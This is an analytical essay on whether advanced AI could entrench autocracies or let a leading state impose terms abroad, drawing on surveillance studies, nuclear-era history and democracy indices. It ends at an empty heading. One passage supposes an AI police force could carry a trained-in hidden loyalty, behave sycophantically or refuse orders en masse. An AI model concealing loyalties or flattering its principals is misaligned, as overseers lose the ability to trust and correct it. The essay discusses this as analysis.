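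The weather is effectively random, but police purchases of AI aren't, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career incentives and found that none explained the result. The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error of c is about 0.12, so the 95% range for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half.

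The result is a reduction of a quarter in how strongly unrest responds to favourable weather, not in the number of protests. In average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had almost exactly as much unrest as the others (a ≈ −0.01), though the technology could still have helped the police if they bought more of it where they expected trouble. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

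A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The theory that AI can replace enforcers predicts this change, but the change is small relative to the whole force, because the average prefecture hired only about 59 officers a year.

The suppliers gained too. Two years after winning its first contract from police in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can support each other, contrary to the common view that autocracies stifle new technology. But they count new software products, most of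 which they acknowledge are small inventions, so their results provide little evidence on whether police contracts would help China build powerful AI.

Xinjiang is the best-known case of this kind of policing, and Anthropic describes repression there on a scale that humans alone could not achieve. The estimates in *AI-tocracy* probably give the region too little weight, because they leave out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's provincial government issued almost 40% of the public-security AI contracts there. The camps and checkpoints also needed large numbers of guards, so software has so far strengthened human enforcers in Xinjiang more than it has replaced them.

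### Digital tools and the survival of regimes

Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their design couldn't have shown that it does, because the same party governed every prefecture throughout the period. Researchers have to compare countries to study regime survival.

The typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then, according to figures from Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported by Democracy Digest. Digital tools began to spread roughly around 2000, but this is a correlation, and other things changed at about the same time. For instance, many weak dictatorships fell when the Cold War ended, and the ones that survived may have been more durable to begin with. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) notes that every dictatorship uses repression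 to some degree, and that the tools have changed.

Better tools could plausibly help a ruler tell his opponents from everyone else. A ruler who can't do that has to buy the loyalty of a great many people or frighten them all. According to the research summary in *How authoritarianism transforms*, Xu Xu found in 2020 that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted, which reduces what a dictator must spend on buying people off. A regime could therefore become more secure while arresting fewer people.

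*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) describes a game-theory model in which a government decides how much to spend on prevention based on what it expects its opponents to do, and they decide whether to organise based on what they expect from the government. This mutual anticipation makes counts of unrest harder to interpret. If protests become rarer, people may be more content, they may have concluded that protest is hopeless, or they may have moved to methods that the police don't yet watch.

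None of these estimates covers language models, which could do much more of a censor's work than facial recognition can. A camera can identify someone at a demonstration, but a language model could read everything that person has written and pick up a complaint phrased as a joke. Censorship can also be part of the model itself. Ding mentions in ChinAI that the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove the censorship and offered the new version. Companies abroad can do this with an open model, but most Chinese users have to use the version their government allows.

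### From entrenched to locked in

A rough calculation shows that an effect of this size would fall far short of making a dictatorship permanent. If a dictatorship lasts 25 years on average and faces the same risk of collapse every year, the annual risk is 1/25, or 4%, and the chance of surviving a century is e^(−0.04 × 100), or about 2%. If we assume, very generously, that facial recognition reduces the risk of collapse by a quarter, as much as it reduces the effect of the weather, the annual risk falls to 3% and the chance of surviving a century rises to about 5%. An even chance of lasting 300 years would require an annual risk of ln(2)/300, or 0.23%, about one-seventeenth of the original figure.

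A dictatorship's total risk of falling is the sum of several risks. If uprisings made up half of the total and AI eliminated them completely, the average dictatorship would last 50 years instead of 25, but coups, successions and wars could still end it. Lock-in requires eliminating nearly all of these risks at once, and the studies of protest cover only one.

When Karnofsky wrote about lock-in on his blog, Cold Takes, he could point only to informal notes by Jess Riedel. Riedel later developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. They argue that human institutions drift because leaders die, their successors want different things, and people disagree about what the founders meant. An AI system's goals, by contrast, are stored as data, so an institution could keep many copies, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed,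 much as computers already protect files from errors. If a new situation left the founders' wishes unclear, the institution could consult an unaltered copy of the original AI. Other AI systems, which would not age or retire, would enforce the rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could pursue the same aims for at least millions of years.

This would solve the succession problem, which surveillance does not. But their argument has two demanding conditions. Developers must be able to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they choose, and the institution must be safe from outside attack. To meet the second condition, the three authors assume that most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution. One country alone would not meet that condition. A nuclear deterrent might be a partial substitute, because it would keep foreign armies out,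 but it wouldn't stop a rigid state from falling further behind its neighbours.

### Problems that obedient machines might not solve

Rulers who punish people for reporting bad news tend not to hear it. AI could help by reading local records directly, without relying on officials who want to look successful. But it could also tell the ruler what he wants to hear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists sycophancy among the behaviours researchers have already seen in AI systems, and a dictator's staff would have good reason to train a system that agreed with him. A system trained to avoid forbidden subjects might also be bad at reporting that a forbidden criticism was true. The ruler could keep an uncensored version for himself, but his rivals would then want access to it.

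Rivalry within the elite could be most dangerous while the new system was being built. Generals and security chiefs are powerful because the ruler needs the people they command. If they saw that machines were about to replace those people, they would have a strong reason to act first. The ruler might reassure them by dividing control of the AI among the army, the police and the party, but that would preserve the rivalry and the possibility of a coup.

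The AI might also be disloyal. Amodei writes that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and that problems can arise in training without showing up in tests. He is worried about humanity in general, but a dictator who replaced his police with such a system would have the same problem. An engineer or a foreign intelligence service might also train a hidden loyalty into it.

The risk would differ from mutiny because an AI police force could refuse all at once. If each of a million human officers had an independent 1% chance of refusing an order, the ruler could expect to lose about 10,000 of them and would still have a police force. A million copies of one model share the same flaws, so a 1% chance that the model refuses could mean a 1% chance of losing the whole force. Human refusals aren't independent either, since officers watch each other, but they usually take time to spread.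 The ruler could reduce the danger by using several different models or by keeping human officers to check the machines, though relying on human officers would bring back some of the dependence he wanted to escape.

These problems make lock-in less likely but not impossible. If developers learn to control powerful AI reliably, the loyalty problem mostly disappears, as does some of the information problem. Success at alignment would therefore make a permanent dictatorship easier to build, at least for a ruler who could obtain the methods.

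### Repression without a lead

A regime does not have to be ahead of the United States in AI to repress its own citizens, because they have no comparable AI. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine and two successions, although the country has never led in any major civilian technology. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones rarely use covert digital repression, while some much less advanced ones use it far more.

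Regimes that can't develop the tools can buy them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States was second, with 215. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country.

| Exporter | Mature democracies as buyers | Weak democracies and autocracies as buyers |
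|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI in total, perhaps because they are richer and buy more technology generally. Beraja and colleagues allow for this by comparing the deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomics. By that measure, autocracies and weak democracies import more surveillance AI than expected, especially from China. They are also more likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest, a pattern that doesn't appear for other advanced technologies or among mature democracies. American exports aren't skewed toward either group.

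The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, and American firms might keep quiet about embarrassing customers. But some announce such deals anyway, as one did in Kuwait, and the results hardly change when Beraja and colleagues leave out American exports. The technology's effects after it arrives are harder to establish. Imports during unrest coincide with a decline in democratic institutions, but a government buying surveillance systems in a crisis is probably also arresting journalists and pressuring judges, which could also explain the decline. Anthropic goes beyond this evidence when it says Chinese exports have enabled other autocrats to stifle dissent more effectively.

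Ding calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He compares the idea to the earlier belief that the internet would spread democracy, and quotes two scholars of internet governance who doubt that Chinese technology increases repression in countries that haven't already embraced authoritarianism. The export study partly supports him, because Beraja and colleagues find no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies import the technology. His doubt is harder to apply to weak democracies, whose governments may be undecided about how authoritarian to become, because a cheap surveillance system could make the authoritarian choice easier.

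A democratic lead would do little by itself to prevent any of this. If Chinese models stay six or seven months behind American ones, Beijing will be able to automate a given police task six or seven months after Washington could. Even the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be short compared with a dictatorship that lasts for centuries.

Chip controls could limit repression even after the Chinese government had a model good enough for police work. The government would need enough chips to run the model continuously if it wanted to read the messages of 1.4 billion people. A shortage would restrict how many people it could watch closely, though less so as models needed less computing power.

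## The historical record of states that could impose terms abroad

Premise 4 is that an autocracy with a decisive advantage would dictate terms to other countries. No state has ever had such an advantage over the whole world, so the evidence has to come from states with smaller leads. The most lopsided lead of modern times belonged to a democracy, the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after August 1945. In that time the Soviet Union still took control of half of Europe and built its own bomb. This may be because a democracy chose not to use its power, which would support Premise 5, or because the nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than the word "monopoly" suggests.

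### The American nuclear monopoly

The US nuclear arsenal was tiny at first. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the American environmental group NRDC, lists the official count from the Department of Energy (1993) beside the group's own higher estimate.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, NRDC estimate | Soviet conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Army occupies most of Eastern Europe |
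| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Troops leave northern Iran; Moscow opposes the Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Communists win a rigged election in Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Communist coup in Prague; blockade of Berlin begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Blockade ends in May; first Soviet nuclear test in August |

In early 1947 none of the United States' atomic bombs was fully assembled. According to official figures, its whole arsenal in 1948 had an explosive power of 1.25 megatons, about as much as one large hydrogen bomb of later decades.

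American planners thought of the bomb mainly as a way to win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Pincher, their first plan for fighting the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946. Bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet industry while the United States mobilised for an invasion. Studies from those years concluded that the Soviet army could easily overrun large parts of Western Europe. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of the country's industry. It also concluded that the attacks would not break the population's will and might strengthen it.

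In June 1946 the American government offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls worked, the United States would dispose of its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The plan would have preserved an American advantage, because it would have stopped Soviet scientists from learning how to make a bomb when American scientists already knew. Even so, few states with a monopoly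 on a weapon have offered to share control of it.

Stalin did much as he liked in the countries his army had occupied. In June 1948 he closed the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months, having gained little.

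The American nuclear monopoly may still have influenced Stalin. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes him as very afraid of the American bomb but pretending not to be. He never attacked the aircraft supplying Berlin. The bomb may therefore have deterred him from going further west, but it didn't make him give up anything he already held.

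### The calls for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and he expected Moscow to give in. Winston Churchill favoured a similar course while he was out of office.

Part of the American military agreed with them. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised that the United States must be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs bracketed these passages so that Truman would consider them carefully. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, attached a letter about making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, which amounted to striking first. Truman rejected preventive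 war in his memoirs, writing, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The idea of preventive war became most public after the American atomic monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards and lost his post. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for it, which was that the effective American superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater than it was then.

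Historians disagree about how close preventive war came to being policy. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, remembered it as a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than most scholars have realised. In an H-Diplo/ISSF review discussion, two of his three reviewers found him a bit too enthusiastic about the idea.

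### Restraint or too few bombs

The Office of Net Assessment report finds each practical reason for American inaction incomplete. If the United States had too few bombs and too weak an army to protect Europe, that doesn't explain why it didn't make more bombs or why it had sent most of its soldiers home. Scientists overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, but even on their estimates it would become a threat. The report concludes that the most important reason was moral, because Americans didn't think of themselves as people who start wars. Russell had regretted that the United States was probably too democratic and humane to do what he proposed.

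The opposing view is that Truman had no decisive advantage to hold back from using, so the years 1945–49 are weak evidence of how a democracy would behave if it had one. During the first months of the Berlin blockade, the United States had, by the official count, fewer atomic bombs than there were target cities in the Harmon Report. Threatening to bomb Moscow would have meant threatening to start a long war in which the Soviet army occupied Paris, and Stalin could see that.

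Truman's behaviour as the arsenal grew helps to separate the two explanations. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, when the Soviet Union probably had a few dozen and no reliable way to deliver them to American cities. Truman still didn't attack, and he fought a costly war in Korea without using a nuclear weapon. If scarcity alone had held him back, his behaviour should have changed. But by then Soviet bombers could have reached London, so more had changed than the size of the American arsenal.

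The scarcity of bombs was also partly a choice. The United States built only four in 1947. Technical problems explain some of the low output, but a government that meant to dictate terms to Moscow would have treated those problems as an emergency.

But this restraint gave little protection to people in a country already at war with the United States. Truman's government had destroyed two Japanese cities in August 1945, killing mostly civilians, and most Americans accepted this because Japan had started the war. Their objection was to striking first. A democracy with a decisive advantage in AI might follow the same rule, and its restraint would then depend heavily on who seemed to have started the fighting.

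A scarcity of bombs may explain most of what happened up to 1948, and restraint more of what happened afterwards. Premise 5 depends on how Stalin would have acted if he had been the first and only leader with the bomb, which nobody can test. His treatment of Poland and Czechoslovakia suggests he would have used it to demand more, but he also believed that capitalist countries would end up fighting one another, so he might have thought he could wait.

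### What nuclear threats have achieved

A compellent threat is a demand, backed by a threat of force, that another country change what it is doing, whereas a deterrent threat only tells the other country not to act. Premise 4 is mostly about compellence. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) covers 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some came from more than one state, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

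| Percentage of threats that succeeded | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger had nuclear weapons | 20 | 32 |
| Challenger had them and the target did not | 16 | 33 |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons, other factors held equal | 29 | 41 |

With other factors adjusted for, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Nuclear states therefore did no better than the rest, and it isn't clear that they did worse. With only 49 cases, the true success rate of nuclear challengers could be anywhere from about 9 to 31%, even if the cases were independent. That range still makes a large benefit from having the bomb unlikely.

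Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion. They can destroy a city but can't be used to occupy a province or free a hostage. Using them to win a dispute would bring a severe international backlash. And the survival of the state making the threat is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept that backlash. In 1979 Iran held American diplomats hostage even though the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads.

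Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist whose own research found that nuclear superiority does help, called the results of an earlier version of Sechser and Fuhrmann's work bizarre (Kroenig 2013). In some of the statistical models, weaker states did better than stronger ones, which he took as a sign that the coding of the cases was biased. Almost nothing except a show of force predicted success. A reader replied that there was no odd finding to explain because conventional strength had a significant effect in only one of 69 models, but Kroenig counted seven. Sechser and Fuhrmann also respond to critics who use older data. They point out that about 85% of the observations in the crisis dataset Kroenig prefers contain no coercive threat. Researchers using that dataset can also count the Gulf War as a coercive victory for the United States, although Iraq rejected the American ultimatum and Washington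 had to fight.

A harder objection is that states choose which threats to make. A powerful state may get what it wants without threatening anyone, and when it does threaten, it may ask for more. If a strong country demands a province and a weak one demands a fishing ground, they could succeed equally often even though strength matters a lot. Sechser and Fuhrmann partly check for this. Only 51% of the nuclear states' demands concerned territory or another country's leadership, compared with 72% of other states' demands, and a model that also estimates when states make threats gives much the same result. But their data don't measure how much a challenger asked for, so a demand for "territory" could mean a border post or half a country.

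Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps have studied the wrong cases, because in most crises involving a nuclear power nobody threatened to use a nuclear weapon. They find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945 and three plausible successes: against Japan in 1945, over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and in the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They argue that in most crises a government that expects to lose gives way early. The governments that hold out are about equally determined, so a count of warheads won't predict who wins. The exception is a surprise, when the target has already committed itself before it learns what the other side can do. If the balance is very uneven, the target will probably concede, and their example is Japan in 1945.

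None of these studies can show what a threat to impose the Baruch Plan would have done, because the United States never made one. The first American entry in Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear-armed states is from 1961, though the lists leave out threats between countries already at war, such as those against Japan. A state that could make a threat but doesn't is either showing restraint or doubts that the threat would work, and we can't tell which from a list of threats.

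### How democracies and autocracies have used a lead

Threats are only one way to impose terms. The same lists contain no entry for Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union crushed a revolt with tanks. Hungary had announced on 1 November that it would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, and the main assault came three days later. By contrast, when France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, they did. France had its own nuclear weapons by then, but the Philippines had none in 1991, when its Senate refused to renew the lease on a large American naval base. The American navy left within about a year, even though the United States was the only remaining superpower.

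American officials largely wrote Japan's postwar constitution, and the United States governed Okinawa until 1972, but Japan had free elections from 1946 and regained its independence in 1952. East Germany, which the Soviet Union occupied after the war, had no free election until 1990. The United States was less respectful of elected governments where it feared communism, and it helped overthrow those of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Even so, American dominance left far more countries free to choose their governments than Soviet dominance did.

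After 1991 the United States had a conventional lead that no rival could match. It annexed no territory, but it bombed Serbia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval and invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. The Iraq war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The United States also fought in Afghanistan for 20 years and lost. The invasion of Iraq is a serious counterexample to any claim, based on the years after 1945, that democracies don't start wars, and it happened when the United States had much less to fear from a strong opponent.

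The colonial record is worse for Premise 5. It may also be the more relevant comparison, because colonial armies sometimes had a decisive local advantage. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a force under British command with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men in a morning and lost about 50. Britain had an elected parliament then, though many men and all women lacked the vote. France had universal male suffrage while it conquered Indochina, Madagascar and Morocco. Elections at home didn't stop British officials from detaining tens of thousands of Kenyans without trial in the 1950s, or the French army from torturing prisoners in Algeria.

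Those people had almost no say in who governed them. In the Algerian assembly that Paris created in 1947, about a million Europeans elected as many members as eight million Muslims did. A democracy answers to its voters, but if it gained a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, nearly everyone subject to its power would be a foreigner. If the United States held that advantage, someone in Lagos would have about as little say over the government in Washington as their grandparents had over the one in London.

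Democracies did, however, find it easier to give up their colonies. French voters approved Algerian independence in a referendum in 1962, after critics in parliament and the press had made the war hard to continue. Portugal, a dictatorship, fought to keep Angola and Mozambique until officers overthrew the government in Lisbon in 1974. The United States also sometimes used its power against colonial rule. The Netherlands, also a democracy, spent the years of the American nuclear monopoly trying to reconquer Indonesia, and Washington helped end that war by threatening to cut off Dutch aid. The United States gave the Philippines independence in 1946, less than a year after it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

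Germany and Japan went to war without any lasting lead. Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, when the French army could probably have driven them out, and his demands grew as his forces did. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although the American economy was several times larger. Both treated the people they conquered with extreme brutality. Germany murdered about six million Jews and planned to starve tens of millions of people in the Soviet Union to make room for German settlers. No colonial crime by a democracy in those decades matches that in both scale and intent. The worst outcome of a decisive advantage therefore looks worse when an autocracy has the advantage, even though democracies have a poor record of ruling people who can't vote.

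### Which autocracies fight

Nazi Germany is a poor guide to autocracies in general. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks classifies autocracies by whether other members of the elite can punish the leader and whether the elite are civilians or soldiers.

| | Elite can punish the leader | Leader is largely free of the elite |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian** | Machine, such as North Vietnam | Boss, such as Stalin |
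| **Military** | Junta, such as Argentina in 1982 | Strongman, such as Idi Amin |

Weeks finds that "machines", her term for civilian autocracies whose leaders answer to other elites, start military disputes about as rarely as democracies do. Colleagues can remove these leaders after a failed war, and those colleagues don't regard force as the normal way to settle a dispute. Juntas are more aggressive because soldiers tend to see force as necessary and effective. Bosses (unconstrained civilian dictators) and strongmen (their military counterparts) are also more aggressive. They face little punishment for failure, often surround themselves with people afraid to disagree, and lose a larger share of the wars they start.

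For most of the period between Deng Xiaoping and Xi Jinping, China fits the description of a machine. Leaders shared power, and the last two before Xi stepped down on a fairly regular schedule. Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, took a third term as Party leader in 2022, filled the Party's top committee with allies and has removed many senior generals. Many China specialists now describe his rule as personal, which would make him a boss. Others point out that he still governs through a disciplined party with about 100 million members, and that he hasn't started a war. The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on whether the elite could remove him, which outsiders will learn only if the elite tries. The labels also predict only averages across many regimes, and individual cases can differ, as when China invaded Vietnam in 1979 under Deng, who was not a boss like Stalin.

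If Weeks is right, Premise 4 is too broad. The danger would come from a particular kind of autocracy, and a Chinese leadership that returned to collective rule might be no more likely than a democracy to start a conflict.

### Whether repression at home means danger abroad

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and doesn't by itself make a country a threat to others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-driven repression in China. The Current Affairs essay therefore proposes asking whether a country is aggressive, whatever its form of government. It adds that treating China as an enemy could create the danger Amodei fears, since each side would see the other's defensive preparations as a threat.

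The objection is right about the logic, and it applies to the part of Aschenbrenner's case that rests on repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, supplies a different kind of evidence. He supports the entente strategy, and would offer China the benefits of AI only if it ended what he calls aggression against Taiwan, Japan, India and in the South China Sea. All of these are disputes over land or water that Beijing claims, so they are weak evidence about its aims further away. (Corr would also have democracies use AI to defeat Chinese censorship so that Chinese citizens could press for democracy. However attractive that sounds, it is a plan for the winner to change another country's political system.)

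Proponents have a better reply, which is that a state's aims depend on what it thinks it can get away with, so China's past behaviour reflects what was possible when it was weaker. American history fits this well. In 1823, with a small navy, the United States could do little more than announce that European powers should stay out of the Americas. By 1898 it had a modern fleet, and it took the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain. As many as 200,000 Filipino civilians died in the war that followed, mostly from hunger and disease. The end of the Cold War had a similar but milder effect. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists include nine American compellent threats in the 46 years to 1990, and eight in the nine years from 1993 to 2001. Some of that increase comes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, but the Soviet Union's absence made it much safer to intervene in them.

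Growing power seems to have made China more careful about open war but more demanding near home. It fought in Korea, in India, on the Soviet border and in Vietnam between 1950 and 1979, when it was poor, and has fought no war since, while becoming the world's second-largest economy. But only a stronger China could have built airstrips on reefs in the South China Sea and ignored an international tribunal that ruled against its claims there in 2016. Its caution about war may be due to the American navy, and a decisive advantage would remove that obstacle.

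The reply makes Premise 4 more plausible but Premise 5 less so. If capability changes what any state attempts, it would also change what the United States attempts, and the evidence for this claim is largely American. Proponents therefore need to show that the same opportunity tempts democracies less than autocracies. The occupations after 1945 support that view, but the Philippines in 1899 does not.

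### From a large lead to a decisive one

The nuclear evidence probably understates what a decisive lead in AI could do. The reasons Sechser and Fuhrmann give for the failure of nuclear threats are specific to a weapon too destructive to use. Drones that can occupy a town, or software that can shut down a port and restart it an hour later, could get the attacker what it wants with little loss to itself and without mass killing, so threats to use them would be easier to believe. A sudden jump in capability would also resemble Downes and Glaser's surprise cases, in which the target has no chance to adjust its plans beforehand.

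Whether a state could use AI to impose terms on a nuclear-armed country depends largely on whether AI could disarm that country first. If it couldn't, *Threading the Needle* (2025) suggests that opportunities for coercion would be rare. A state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, but it has to win while staying below the level of violence at which the rival would use its nuclear weapons, and the rival can deliberately lower that level. Better conventional weapons would help more with winning than with staying below the threshold.

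Evidence about regimes is harder to apply to AI, because past leaders held back mostly for fear of the consequences. In the regimes Weeks calls machines, leaders are cautious because their colleagues can punish them for losing a war. A leader who was certain to win would have less to fear from those colleagues, and if AI also freed him from needing their cooperation, the machine could become what Weeks calls a boss regime. Democracies could lose a similar restraint. Voters turned against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq partly because their own soldiers were dying, and a war fought by autonomous weapons would remove that reason to object.

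Only a belief that starting wars is wrong would restrain a state regardless of what it stood to lose. The Office of Net Assessment report credits this belief for American conduct before 1949. The belief may be real, but nobody has seen it tested in a government that could have had everything it wanted with almost no sacrifice. The nearest tests were in the colonies, and they went badly for the colonized people.

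## Present-day evidence on how a democratic winner would behave

The democracy most likely to win is the United States, which has the leading AI companies and most of the chips. Truman's restraint when only the United States had the bomb is some evidence of how it would behave, but that was 80 years ago. Premise 5, that a democratic winner would behave better than an autocratic one, depends on the current state of American institutions and on whether they would still work once AI could do the jobs of soldiers and officials.

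### Who would hold the power

A democracy "winning" could mean that its government, its president, or a company based there controls the most powerful AI, or that an alliance shares it. Premise 5 is a different claim in each case.

The claim is most plausible if Congress sets the rules for powerful AI, courts enforce them, and voters can replace the people in charge. But the armed forces and intelligence agencies take orders from the president, so without special rules from Congress, the president and a few officials would control a military AI. Premise 5 would then depend on what could stop them between elections.

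For now, the most capable AI systems belong to companies run by unelected executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. If one of these companies held the decisive advantage, Premise 5 would be a claim about its executives' character and about anyone who could overrule them. OpenAI's board tried to overrule Altman in November 2023 by dismissing him, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees succeeded because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. Staff could also use that power against a chief executive, but they would lose it if AI did their work.

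An alliance would be safest if each member could stop the others from misusing the AI. It isn't clear that Amodei's entente would work that way, because most of the compute would stay American, and members with cheap access to the models but no way to switch them off would have little control over the US government.

### The condition of American democracy

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project rates countries on a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. The index combines the quality of elections, freedom of speech and association, and limits on a country's leaders, such as a legislature that investigates them and courts they obey. Five or more experts on a country typically rate each indicator independently.

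*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord et al., 2026) gives the United States a score of 0.57 for 2025 and no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. The country fell from 20th to 51st of 179 in a year, and now ranks between Slovakia and Greece. Of V-Dem's 25,464 annual country scores since 1789, only 36 reflect a larger one-year drop. China ranked 171st, with a score of 0.04.

| American score | 2024 | 2025 |
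|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Limits set by Congress | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Congress's checks on the president weakened most. Nord and colleagues judge that Congress is now unlikely to investigate illegal or unethical conduct by the executive. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He also dismissed inspectors general, the independent officials who look for abuses in government, at 17 or more agencies. These officials would have to notice and stop a president who misused powerful AI. The courts' score fell much less. V-Dem rates elections only in the years they take place, so the 2025 scores still use its rating of the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair.

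The main criticism of scores like these is that experts may have become more pessimistic without democracies becoming worse. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, surveyed more objective indicators, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. They couldn't rule out a decline that only expert judgement can detect. The drop in the American score in 2025 is largely of that kind, since election results don't show that Congress has stopped questioning the executive. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, a reply to Little and Meng, found that scholars who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts in the same surveys. That makes a bias specific to V-Dem's coders less likely, though experts as a whole could still be too pessimistic.

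In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to its "inflated language" and to some of its ways of averaging. They mainly dispute how it describes the world as a whole, not the American decline, which they call the big story of the year. V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, a range that should contain the true value about two times in three. Even the top of that range is well below the estimate for 2024.

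Other surveys also suggest a decline, but a smaller one. The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* reports that about 600 political scientists gave American democracy an average of 57 out of 100, compared with 67 in December 2024. Bright Line Watch, which runs those surveys, found some recovery in July 2026, although the experts still had serious concerns (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026).

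### What Anthropic and the Department of War each wanted

A contract negotiation provides the most direct evidence of how the US government responds to limits on AI. Federal contractors had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted it for its own AI platform. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

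Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The department replied that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). The department has a good democratic argument, because a company that can veto a military operation has a power that nobody elected it to hold, and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Another company might use the same power to protect a foreign customer.

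The department's position is weaker on what "lawful" allows. If Amodei is right that the government could legally record every public conversation, then a promise to obey the law permits much of what he fears. The department may have wanted the freedom to do these things without planning to do them. But accepting the two limits would have ruled out only uses it had no plans for, so its refusal suggests that it valued either the uses or the principle very highly.

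### What the government did

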